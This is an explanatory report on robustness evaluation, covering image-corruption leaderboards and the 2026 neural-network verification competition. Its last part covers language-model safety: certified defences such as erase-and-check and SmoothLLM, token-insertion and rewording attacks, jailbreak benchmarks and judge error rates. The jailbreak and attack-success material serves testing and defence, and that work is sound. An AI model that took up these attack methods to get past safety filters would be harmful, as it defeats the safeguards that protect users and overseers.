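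In May 2022 the maintainers added ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the 3D geometry of a scene to produce more realistic corruptions, such as fog that thickens with distance. It also tests whether models have overfitted to ImageNet-C. In the same month, the maintainers found that their program had been resizing and cropping ImageNet-C images that were already the right size. Correcting this swapped the top two entries. The corruption leaderboards have had little activity since. In the mirrored documentation, the newest CIFAR entries and the ImageNet leader all date from 2022.

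Other benchmarks, such as MultiRobustBench, test models against several types of attack. A model's score then depends on how the benchmark combines the results. If a model classifies 70 of 100 images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack and 70 under a rotation attack, its average accuracy is 70%, but it may classify as few as 40 correctly if the attacker can choose between the two attacks for each image. Nicholas Carlini criticised DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for reporting averages over attacks instead of the worst case.

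Benchmarks for unforeseen attacks test a model on changes that its developers did not train against, because a defender rarely knows in advance what an attacker will do. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that its largest networks, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, improved on the previous best robust accuracy by about 14 points for ℓ2 attacks and about 13 for ℓ1 attacks, where the sum of all changes is limited. Both kinds of attack are still bounded by a norm, so the result doesn't show how the networks would handle rotations or changes of colour.

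Croce and colleagues suggested combined norms, adversarial patches and unseen perturbations as possible new leaderboards. The documentation still describes only leaderboards for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and corruptions.

### CIFAR-10 and deployed systems

Few deployed systems classify small images into ten categories, and the general objections to small norm balls also apply to the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues agree that a good leaderboard result doesn't guarantee safety in use.

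They argue that research on such robustness has other benefits, citing work in which robust networks transfer better to new tasks or are easier to interpret. They also tested their collection on CIFAR-10.1, a newly gathered test set, and on pictures from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy did better on both, but these networks often had higher standard accuracy too, which alone could explain the result.

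The leaderboard also doesn't show how much accuracy a network loses by being made robust. Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on the four boards with ordinary ones. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, the robust models were on average 12.0 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary network. The average gap was 29.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 on ImageNet. Much of this gap comes from differences in architecture. For models with a published ordinary version of exactly the same architecture, the average gaps were 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points, respectively.

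Sorting by robust accuracy can also hide a better choice for a particular user. MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, ranks third on CIFAR-100 with 41.80% robust accuracy, 0.86 points behind the leader. Its standard accuracy is 83.08%, almost eight points higher than the leader's. An operator who expects few attacks would probably prefer it.

Some weaknesses appear only in measurements that don't count toward the ranking. Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their stated probabilities suggest. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network, though rescaling the scores removes much of the difference. A system that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a person for review would send many correct ones. Robustness also varied widely between classes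 and was particularly low for "deer" under ℓ∞ attacks, so an operator who cares most about one class needs the figure for that class.

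## Comparing verifiers in the annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) ranks verifiers on a fixed set of networks and properties, whereas RobustBench ranks networks under a fixed attack. VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020, and the organisers presented the results of the seventh edition in Lisbon in July 2026.

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one classifier paired with each of 100 test images. For each instance, the verifier must prove the property or produce a counterexample before time runs out.

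### A query in two files

The network comes as an ONNX file, a common format that stores its layers and weights as a graph of operations. The property comes as a VNN-LIB file, which states the conditions a counterexample must meet, so "unsat" means that no counterexample exists and the property is proven.

For the toy network at ε = 1, the query looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0, apart from an opening line that gives the version:

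```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1]  1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0]  Y[1]))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X[0] and X[1] are the inputs x1 and x2. Y[0] is the score of the correct class and Y[1] the score of the other class. The first four assertions describe the box, and the last requires the correct class not to win. A counterexample must satisfy all five, and none exists, so the right answer is "unsat". If 1.5 replaces 1.0 throughout, the right answer is "sat", and (1.5, 0) is a valid counterexample. A classifier with ten classes needs nine comparisons joined by "or" in the last line, because any of the other nine could win.

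According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the word "real" allows the verifier to treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, even though the deployed program rounds. With "float32" instead, the query would be about the network as it runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

The competition adopted VNN-LIB in its second edition. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, described the principles behind the version then in use, but version 1.0 never had a formal grammar. Each team wrote its own program to read the files, so the programs accepted slightly different versions of the language. Even published examples differ. The one in *TorchVNNLIB*, a post about loading such files quickly, first declares a variable called X_0. Roy and colleagues' example uses X0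 without declaring it, so readers must know that X means an input. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* documents its loader, which turns a file into lists of lower and upper input limits and a set of output constraints.

Version 1.0 also allowed only one network with one input and one output. Benchmark designers worked around these limits by changing the network. In LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering an aircraft on a taxiway, the property compares the output with a formula in the inputs, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. In ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark, they built the property's sines and cosines into the network because VNN-LIB couldn't express them. In both cases, the verifier checks a different file from the one an operator would deploy.

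VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar, number types and a mathematical definition of what each query means. A query can refer to several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network. An engineer could ask, for example, whether the sum of the two ReLU outputs in the toy network can exceed 2. An engineer could also ask whether raising one input can ever lower an output, by declaring two copies of the same network and comparing their outputs. Declaring the copies identical lets the verifier reuse limits computed for one copy on the other.

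In December 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced ready-made parsers for several programming languages and reported that they were 2 to 1,000 times faster than some tools' own parsers. In 2026, every benchmark in the main track came in both versions 1.0 and 2.0, and four benchmarks in a second track came only in version 2.0. Tools still differ in their support for version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues list a new entrant, Agate, whose parser could not yet read strict inequalities, and tools fell back to version 1.0 when they encountered something unfamiliar. Only four tools scored on a version 2.0 benchmark that compares pairs of similar networks, and only two scored on one with several kinds of input.

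ONNX still has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Roy and colleagues therefore leave the arithmetic to a separate description for each ONNX version, so reproducing a result requires both version numbers.

### Rules and scoring

The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and an A10G graphics card, and three used one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card. The tools' developers supply the settings. The time limits in two of the 2026 benchmarks add up to 15.0 and 11.5 hours, above the six-hour maximum in the rules. Tools take between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds to start, and the organisers adjust the time limits for this.

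A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. "Unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing. A tool with c correct and w wrong answers on a benchmark therefore gets

10·c − 150·w points.

One wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. If a tool is right with probability p, answering gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p is above 15/16, or 93.75%, so a tool with a 90% chance of being right scores better on average by returning "unknown".

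Speed earns no extra points. On the first ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and NNV took 98.3, and both received 10 points. Some editions before 2025 gave a bonus for speed.

The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the scores across benchmarks. A negative total counts as zero. Scaling stops large benchmarks from dominating. SafeNLP, which tests small sentence classifiers, contains 1,080 of the 3,373 main-track instances but contributes at most 100 of the 2,400 available points.

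A single answer can therefore matter much more on a small benchmark. On SoundnessBench, which has 60 instances, α,β-CROWN got 59 right and one wrong, for 440 points. Vibecheck got 53 right and none wrong, for 530. After scaling, α,β-CROWN had 83.0 and Vibecheck 100. If α,β-CROWN had answered "unknown" on the instance it got wrong, it would have had 100 and Vibecheck 89.8. The wrong answer narrowed α,β-CROWN's overall lead from about 93 points to 65. On SafeNLP, it would have lost 1.4 points for the same mistake.

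### The 2026 results

The main, or "regular", track consists of benchmarks that at least half the participants voted to include. The remaining benchmarks with at least one vote form the "extended" track. The table gives the results of the regular track. Its last column comes from Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 edition.

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Place in 2025 |
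|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | – |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 3 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 2 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 5 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 4 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | – |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | – |
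| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | – |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | – |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 6 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 | 7 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 | – |

The 2026 report is inconsistent about which benchmarks belong to which track. One table lists 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones, while an overview table labels 16 as regular and nine as extended, the same numbers as in 2025. The first table is correct, because α,β-CROWN's results on the 24 benchmarks add up to its total regular-track score of 2344.0, apart from rounding. The report mentions eleven teams but thirteen tools because Stony Brook and Vanderbilt universities entered two each.

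α,β-CROWN solved 93.8% of the regular instances and Vibecheck, a newcomer that a coding agent wrote, solved 92.1%. More than half of the 65-point gap between them comes from one benchmark of 45 traffic-sign queries, on which α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck 22. These two tools are far ahead of the rest, but the results give little reason to prefer one to the other for a new problem.

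Third place depended on the penalty for wrong answers. NeuralSAT solved 963 SafeNLP instances but gave 86 wrong answers, for a total of −3,270 points, which became a benchmark score of zero. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and 1814.7 in total, just ahead of PyRAT. A buyer can't tell from the ranking alone whether a tool is slow or sometimes wrong.

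The ranking also doesn't show which benchmarks a tool attempted. Bright solved more instances than NNV or CORA but finished behind both, because it supports only some types of network and attempted only 11 benchmarks. Someone with a plain ReLU classifier would learn more from Bright's results on that kind of network than from its seventh place. On the MetaRoom benchmark, for example, it solved 99 of 100 instances, as many as α,β-CROWN.

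The competition awarded some points for answers that aren't proofs. SobolBox estimates a network's output range by sampling and searching for extremes, and answers "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The scoring still counts them as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. These "unsat" results make up 204 of SobolBox's 559 solved instances. Anyone choosing a verifier for a safety case therefore needs the tool descriptions as well as the scores.

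### SuperSimple as a baseline

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple to find out how much of the competition requires an advanced verifier. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample with PGD, then attempts a proof with CROWN and α-CROWN. If neither works, it returns "unknown". It never splits a query into cases, and it ran on the machine without a graphics card.

It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%. That figure overstates what simple methods can do, because 823 of those instances are from SafeNLP. On the other 23 benchmarks it solved 32%, compared with 91% for α,β-CROWN.

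SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that a standard attack can find most of the competition's counterexamples, while most proofs need branch and bound or another advanced method. An evaluator who mainly wants to find failures can start with a simple tool and miss few that a stronger verifier would find, but one who needs certificates needs the stronger verifier.

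Kaulen also wanted to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 instances of MalBeWare, a malware classifier. On CORA, it solved 147 of 180 instances, while the best tools solved 152. These benchmarks no longer separate good verifiers from basic ones, although the unsolved part of CORA may still be useful.

### How proposers choose the instances

Anyone can propose a benchmark, and the proposers decide which instances it contains. Their methods vary widely:

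| Benchmark | Instances | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | Four safety rules on all 45 networks, and six more on one network each |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | Random test images, without those that plain CROWN can prove; about 18% have known counterexamples |
| ViT, two small image transformers | 200 | Random test images, without those that CROWN-like bounds can prove or PGD can break |
| ml4acopf | 69 | Size of the change and limit on violations adjusted so that simple PGD finds no counterexample easily |
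| ReLUSplitter | 120 | Instances from older benchmarks, and harder versions of them |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | Logic puzzles turned into networks, half of them solvable |

ReLUSplitter makes a query harder without changing the function that the network computes. It turns stable ReLUs into undecided ones. To see how this is possible, take a ReLU whose input h is always positive, so its output is h. For any number c,

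h = c + ReLU(h − c) − ReLU(c − h).

If h can be above or below c, the right-hand side computes the same value but contains two undecided ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, while SuperSimple solved 52.

Removing easy instances makes sense in a contest between verifiers, since an instance that every tool solves doesn't help rank them. But the remaining instances no longer represent the test set. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 images. It misclassifies 400 of them or fails on them under a quick attack, plain CROWN proves another 400 robust, and the remaining 200 become a benchmark. If a verifier proves 127 of these, its success rate on the benchmark is 63.5%, but the classifier's certified accuracy is (400 + 127)/1,000, or 52.7%. With 700 failures and 100 easy proofs, the same success rate would give a certified accuracy of 22.7%.

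SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, as many as α,β-CROWN. It didn't prove any instances robust, mostly because the proposers had already filtered out the images that CROWN can prove robust.

"Solved" instances include counterexamples as well as proofs, so a high share can mean that the networks are not robust. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the instances in both the CIFAR-100 and the traffic-sign benchmarks. It found 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples for CIFAR-100, but its 36 solved traffic-sign instances were all counterexamples, and no tool proved any instance of that benchmark robust.

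Filtering out known counterexamples also makes false proofs hard to expose. On the ViT benchmark, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's result also lowered the other verifiers' scores. α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs earned 61.5 points, but would have earned 100 without ACT.

### Who tunes and who proposes

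The developers of a tool know most of the benchmarks weeks before they submit it, and may choose different settings for each. NNV's developers, for example, pick the starting method according to the size and type of the networks. Competition results therefore show how well a verifier performs when its own developers configure it. Someone who runs the tool with default settings on a new network may get considerably worse results. But NeuralSAT's developers report that they do no tuning, so its results may be closer to what a user can expect.

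König, Bosman and colleagues examined this difference in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), comparing verifiers from a user's point of view on 79 image classifiers. They found that no single tool was best on every problem, so running several could help. The tools have changed since then, and in 2026 Vibecheck solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on only one regular benchmark, by a single instance. But two tools with the same total may solve different instances, so a second verifier is still worth trying on queries that the first does not resolve.

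Participants also write many of the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's team proposed seven of the 24, but the scores don't show that this helped it take first place. α,β-CROWN scored the full 100 points on each of the other 17 benchmarks and lost points on three of its team's own. Across all seven of its team's benchmarks, it averaged 92.0 points and Vibecheck averaged 92.3. PyRAT averaged 84 points on the other 17 but only 54 on these seven. These seven may suit the methods that the top two tools share, or they may just be harder.

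Some organisers also compete, and six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report belong to a team that entered a tool. This is difficult to avoid in a small field, but the organisers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can recalculate the ranking.

### Small networks and tiny changes

Many of the networks are far smaller than the image classifiers used today. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The two transformers have at most 76,000, and the proposers made them shallower and narrower and replaced one type of layer to make verification possible. The object-detection benchmark uses a version of the YOLOv2 detector with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one.

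The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for this network. The instances range from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 input values, so the result doesn't mean that verifiers can handle networks of that size at every radius.

In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves through a room, and a typical instance lets it shift by only 0.01 millimetres or turn by only 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances, but if a robot's camera vibrates by a tenth of a millimetre, those proofs cover almost none of its movement. An evaluator should therefore check the size of the perturbation before interpreting the success rate.

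### Comparing one year with another

The competition scores tools against each other in a given year, which makes progress hard to track. The final ranking in 2025 included seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks, with a maximum score of 1,600. In 2026 it included thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with a maximum of 2,400. A tool can also lose points without getting worse if another tool raises the best result on a benchmark. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, although both reports list the same version of its code. If the 2026 entry is accurate, and not copied from the previous year, only the competition changed.

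Hardware choices also changed. PyRAT came third in both years, but ran without a graphics card in 2025 and with one in 2026.

Benchmarks that stay the same are more useful for judging progress. Reluplex needed about 110 hours for a single ACAS Xu rule in 2017. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Part of that gain comes from faster machines, and the benchmark can now show further progress only in speed, which earns no points.

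α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and nine tools solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 190 are in five benchmarks: ViT, CIFAR-100, CORA, Tiny ImageNet and the benchmark of networks from certified training. It solved 38 of the 60 instances in the last of these, which has the most room for improvement among the benchmarks designed to be difficult for current verifiers.

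Ladner and colleagues suggest several changes for future editions, including less tuning and a set of scored benchmarks kept for comparisons between years. In 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform, which can run a tool on a local server in the same way as in the competition. An evaluator can use it to test two or three leading verifiers on a sample of their own queries, with the radius and time limit their application needs.

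## Evaluating language models

A robustness query for an image classifier needs an original picture, a distance and a correct class. Language models take in and return text, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts and no simple test of whether an answer is wrong. Researchers have proved robustness for a few narrow versions of the problem and test the rest by attacking the model.

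### Stating the property for text

Most language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can change an image slightly by brightening one pixel by one level, but can change a token only by replacing it with another from the list.

The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of someone asking a medical chatbot whether it is safe to take painkillers with a glass of wine. Replacing "wine" with "water" changes one word but also changes the right answer. In contrast, "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" share almost no words but ask the same thing. A perturbation set that allows any one-word change would include the painkiller question with "water" but exclude the reworded robot question.

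Wrong outputs are also harder to define. An evaluator can compare a classifier's answer with a label, but a chatbot can refuse or comply in many ways, so a judge, either a person or another model, has to decide whether each reply is acceptable. Robustness then means that the judge accepts the model's reply to every prompt in the perturbation set, so it depends on the judge as well as the model.

Many chatbots generate text partly at random, so a definition of their robustness has to include a probability. If a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

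### Certificates against word substitutions

The simplest perturbation set for text lets the attacker replace each word with a synonym from a fixed list. The set is finite but grows quickly with sentence length. A 20-word sentence with four allowed synonyms for each word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion.

A verifier can cover every combination of synonyms without listing them all. Suppose a film-review classifier adds up a score for each word and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. "Good" scores 2.0, and its synonyms "fine" and "decent" score 1.2 and 0.8. "Film" scores 0, and its synonym "movie" scores −0.1. The lowest possible total for "good film" is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the classifier calls all six versions positive.

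In a neural network, the words interact, so adding up the worst scores no longer works. The network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The verifier instead draws a region around the embeddings of a word's allowed synonyms and propagates bounds through the layers, as for images. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes several such verifiers. POPQORN handles recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. DeepT uses zonotopes to certify transformers, the type of network behind current language models, against synonym replacement.

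The value of these certificates is limited by the quality of the synonym list. If the list includes "lamp" as a synonym for "light", a model may have to give the same answer for "a light suitcase" and "a lamp suitcase" to be certified. The certificates don't cover typing errors, added words or reordered sentences unless the evaluator includes them in the set of allowed changes.

### safeNLP and the embedding gap

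The safeNLP benchmark in the verification competition allows whole sentences to change. Ladner and colleagues describe its two tasks. One is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, because EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The other concerns medical questions, where a bad answer could cause harm. The proposers built the queries as follows:

1. They took a sentence from the class to be recognised and generated variants with the same meaning, by changing characters, changing words or having a language model rephrase it.
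2. They used Sentence-BERT, a network that represents a whole sentence as one list of numbers, to turn each variant into a point in a 30-dimensional space.
3. They drew the smallest box that contained all these points.
4. They asked the verifier to prove that a small classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,200 parameters. It could screen questions before a larger model answers them.

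The proof covers only this classifier, not Sentence-BERT, the far larger network that maps each sentence to a point in the embedding space. Casadio and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between regions of that space and sentences the embedding gap. It causes three problems.

Most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. A 30-dimensional box has over a billion corners, but it encloses the variants of a single sentence. A counterexample may therefore be harmless, as with impossible network-traffic records, because there may be no sentence a user could type that produces it.

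A proof may also cover very few of the sentences that people will write. Casadio and colleagues found that smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences with the same meaning. A verifier could verify every region around a set of training sentences even if no user's question fell inside one.

The third problem is that a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside the box. In one example from the study, the user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model rephrased this as a question about enjoying conversation, which no longer asks about the chatbot. If both sentences fall inside the same verified box, the classifier is guaranteed to give them the same label, and so to get one of them wrong.

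The shape of the region matters too. Suppose the variants of a sentence lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest upright box around them also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), far from every variant. A narrow box turned to follow the diagonal leaves these corners out. Casadio and colleagues found that regions of this kind, built from variants, were easier to verify than ordinary balls around each sentence and more likely to contain new sentences. Training the classifier on attacks within these regions helped further.

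An evaluator should therefore ask for three figures: the share of regions that the verifier proved, the share of new paraphrases that fall inside a proven region, and the share of sentences with a different meaning that fall inside one. Computing the last two requires only test sentences and the embedding network.

### Erasing parts of the prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes erase-and-check, a certification method that does not rely on embeddings. It adds a guarantee to any safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The guarantee assumes that the attacker inserts up to d extra tokens into a harmful request to get it past the filter.

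Erase-and-check removes up to d tokens from the incoming prompt in every way the threat model allows. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful. One of the shortened versions must have exactly the attacker's tokens removed, which leaves the original request. If the filter labels that request harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt regardless of which tokens the attacker inserted.

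This makes certified accuracy easy to measure without running any attacks. If the filter catches 92% of a set of harmful requests with nothing added, erase-and-check catches at least 92% of them after any allowed insertion.

The price is the number of filter runs, which depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. For an incoming prompt of 100 tokens, the maximum numbers are:

| Allowed insertion | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
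|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 166,751 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

The paper names running time as the method's main limitation. Full protection against 20 scattered tokens is out of reach at any speed.

The extra checks also cause more harmless prompts to be rejected, because each check gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject about 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure may be lower because mistakes on nearly identical texts are not independent, but the paper confirms that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the erase length grows, especially with Llama 2 as the filter. Certified accuracy means little without the false alarm rate, since a filter that rejects everything has a certified accuracy of 100%.

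The guarantee also assumes that the prompt still contains the original request, token for token. If an attacker rewords or translates the request, the prompt falls outside the perturbation set.

### Voting over altered prompts

Randomized smoothing also has a version for text. Gaussian noise can't be added to words, but a program can make many copies of the text, hide random words in each, and take a vote over the model's predictions. The robustness guarantee then comes from a simple counting argument instead of the theorem about Gaussian noise.

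Suppose a classifier sorts 50-word prompts into two classes, and each copy shows it only five randomly chosen words, with the rest masked. If an attacker replaces k words, the copy stays the same unless it shows at least one of them. The chance that it shows none is

C(50 − k, 5) / C(50, 5),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For k = 3, this is 72.4%, so the attack can change at most 27.6% of the votes. A class with more than 77.6% of the votes therefore keeps its majority whichever three words the attacker replaces. For k = 1, a share above 60% is enough, and for k = 5 it has to be above 92.3%. As with images, the program only has a sample of the votes and needs a lower confidence bound on the share.

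The argument assumes that the attacker replaces words without adding any. It also needs a classifier that works well with a tenth of the text. Such a classifier may be realistic for identifying the topic of a long message, but less so for the painkiller question, where the answer depends on a single word.

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, applies voting to chatbots. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt, collects the replies and returns one that agrees with the majority. Its guarantee holds only if the attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. This is plausible for a string of meaningless characters that a program has tuned to one model, but an attack written in ordinary sentences may still work after many such changes, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

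### How large a transformer can be certified

Verifying a transformer directly is harder than verifying a ReLU classifier because the transformer's attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If two such quantities are always equal and each ranges from −1 to 1, their product is never negative, but interval analysis ignores the link between them and gives a lower bound of −1. Zonotopes keep part of this link, which is one reason verifiers of language models often use them.

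*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests two language models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2, that are far larger than the two networks in the competition's ViT benchmark. BERT-tiny is a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2 is a text generator from 2019 with 124 million. For GPT-2, the property is that the highest-scoring of 50,257 tokens stays the same when the input embeddings change by up to ε. At ε = 0.002, the method certified this property for 20 of 50 text samples.

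The method behind these certificates approximates how the network responds to small changes and multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, so the certificates are not proofs like those from image verifiers. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were false. With a factor of 2.0, the tests found no false certificates, including among the 20 samples certified at ε = 0.002. Even if the tests missed no errors, 20 correct certificates out of 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 14%.

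*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to language models. CORA's zonotope bounds are sound, though they may be too loose to prove anything. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) also verifies transformers over perturbed embeddings, and leaves the choice of verifier open.

Even a sound certificate for GPT-2 at this radius would give little assurance against attacks. It covers a word substitution only if the new word's embedding is almost identical to the original's. It also covers only one token of the reply, so to certify a ten-token reply, the verifier has to succeed at all ten steps. If each step succeeded 40% of the time, independently of the others, the verifier would certify about one such reply in 10,000.

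### Jailbreak benchmarks

Evaluators of chatbots therefore rely on attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a reply that a judge considers a violation. Like accuracy under attack, it covers only the attacks that evaluators tried.

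Two benchmarks from 2024 made such figures easier to compare. HarmBench provided 510 harmful requests and a model trained to judge the replies. JailbreakBench provided 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. The harmless requests help expose a defence that refuses everything. Both lists are public, so developers can train their models to refuse exactly these requests.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, is developing a jailbreak benchmark with more formal procedures. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the draft version of October 2025. The benchmark starts from 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime and privacy. A program rewrites each prompt with a set of known jailbreak tactics, and a judge labels the replies to both the original and the rewritten prompts. The main result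 is the resilience gap, the share of acceptable replies without attack minus the share under attack.

The team tested 39 models with publicly available weights. The average share of acceptable replies fell from 79.89% without attack to 60.07% under attack, and every model did worse. In a smaller test on prompts that combine text and pictures, the average for five models fell from 83.25% to 57.98%.

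Like image benchmarks that average over several attacks, the score can hide a tactic that almost always works. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs only one success, and that weak tactics dilute the effect of strong ones on their score. They keep the tactics secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't check whether the selection is representative.

Goel and colleagues planned a full version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. In February, MLCommons instead published version 0.7, a method for choosing attacks, which it describes as "not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by how they manipulate the model and assign each prompt to exactly one category, so that an auditor can see which kinds of attack a test covers.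 In June 2026, MLCommons' public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, still showed the draft results without the models' names, so a buyer couldn't use them to choose a model.

Both versions also leave out attacks that build up over a conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, compared single prompts with longer conversations. Attack success rates differed by as much as 55 percentage points for one model and by 35 points in the opposite direction for another, so an evaluator can't infer one rate from the other.

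### How judge errors distort a low rate

Goel and colleagues measured their judge's errors on 921 items with known labels, which they varied using all the attack tactics. The judge missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable replies. They chose it over four other candidates, one of which wrongly flagged only 1.3% of acceptable replies but missed 84.8% of violations. They write that the chosen judge isn't accurate enough for version 1.0.

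If t is the true share of violations, the judge reports on average

r = t × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − t) × false positive rate.

The table compares this judge with a hypothetical better one that misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies:

| True attack success rate | Reported by the better judge | Reported by the v0.5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 29.7% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 30.2% |
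| 10% | 11.3% | 35.0% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 56.3% |

At a true rate of 50%, false positives and misses partly cancel out. At 1%, even the better judge reports nearly three times the true rate, because almost all the replies are acceptable and any of them could be wrongly flagged. If a developer cut the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.1%.

The same effect distorts the benchmark's grades. A model's grade depends on its violation rate divided by that of a reference model. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as "Good", and 3 or more as "Poor". Suppose the reference model's true rate is 2% and another model's is 8%. The true ratio is 4, but the v0.5 judge would report rates of about 31% and 34%, a ratio of 1.1, and the second model would get a "Good". The top grade requires a rate of at most 0.1%, so a perfectly safe model would miss it if the judge wrongly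 flagged more than one reply in 1,000.

Solving the formula for t gives a corrected rate:

t = (r − false positive rate) / (1 − miss rate − false positive rate).

Under attack, the judge flagged 39.93% of replies on average, which corrects to about 19%. Without attack, it flagged 20.11%, and the same correction gives −18%, which is impossible. The judge must therefore have a lower false positive rate on replies to ordinary prompts than on replies to jailbreaks.

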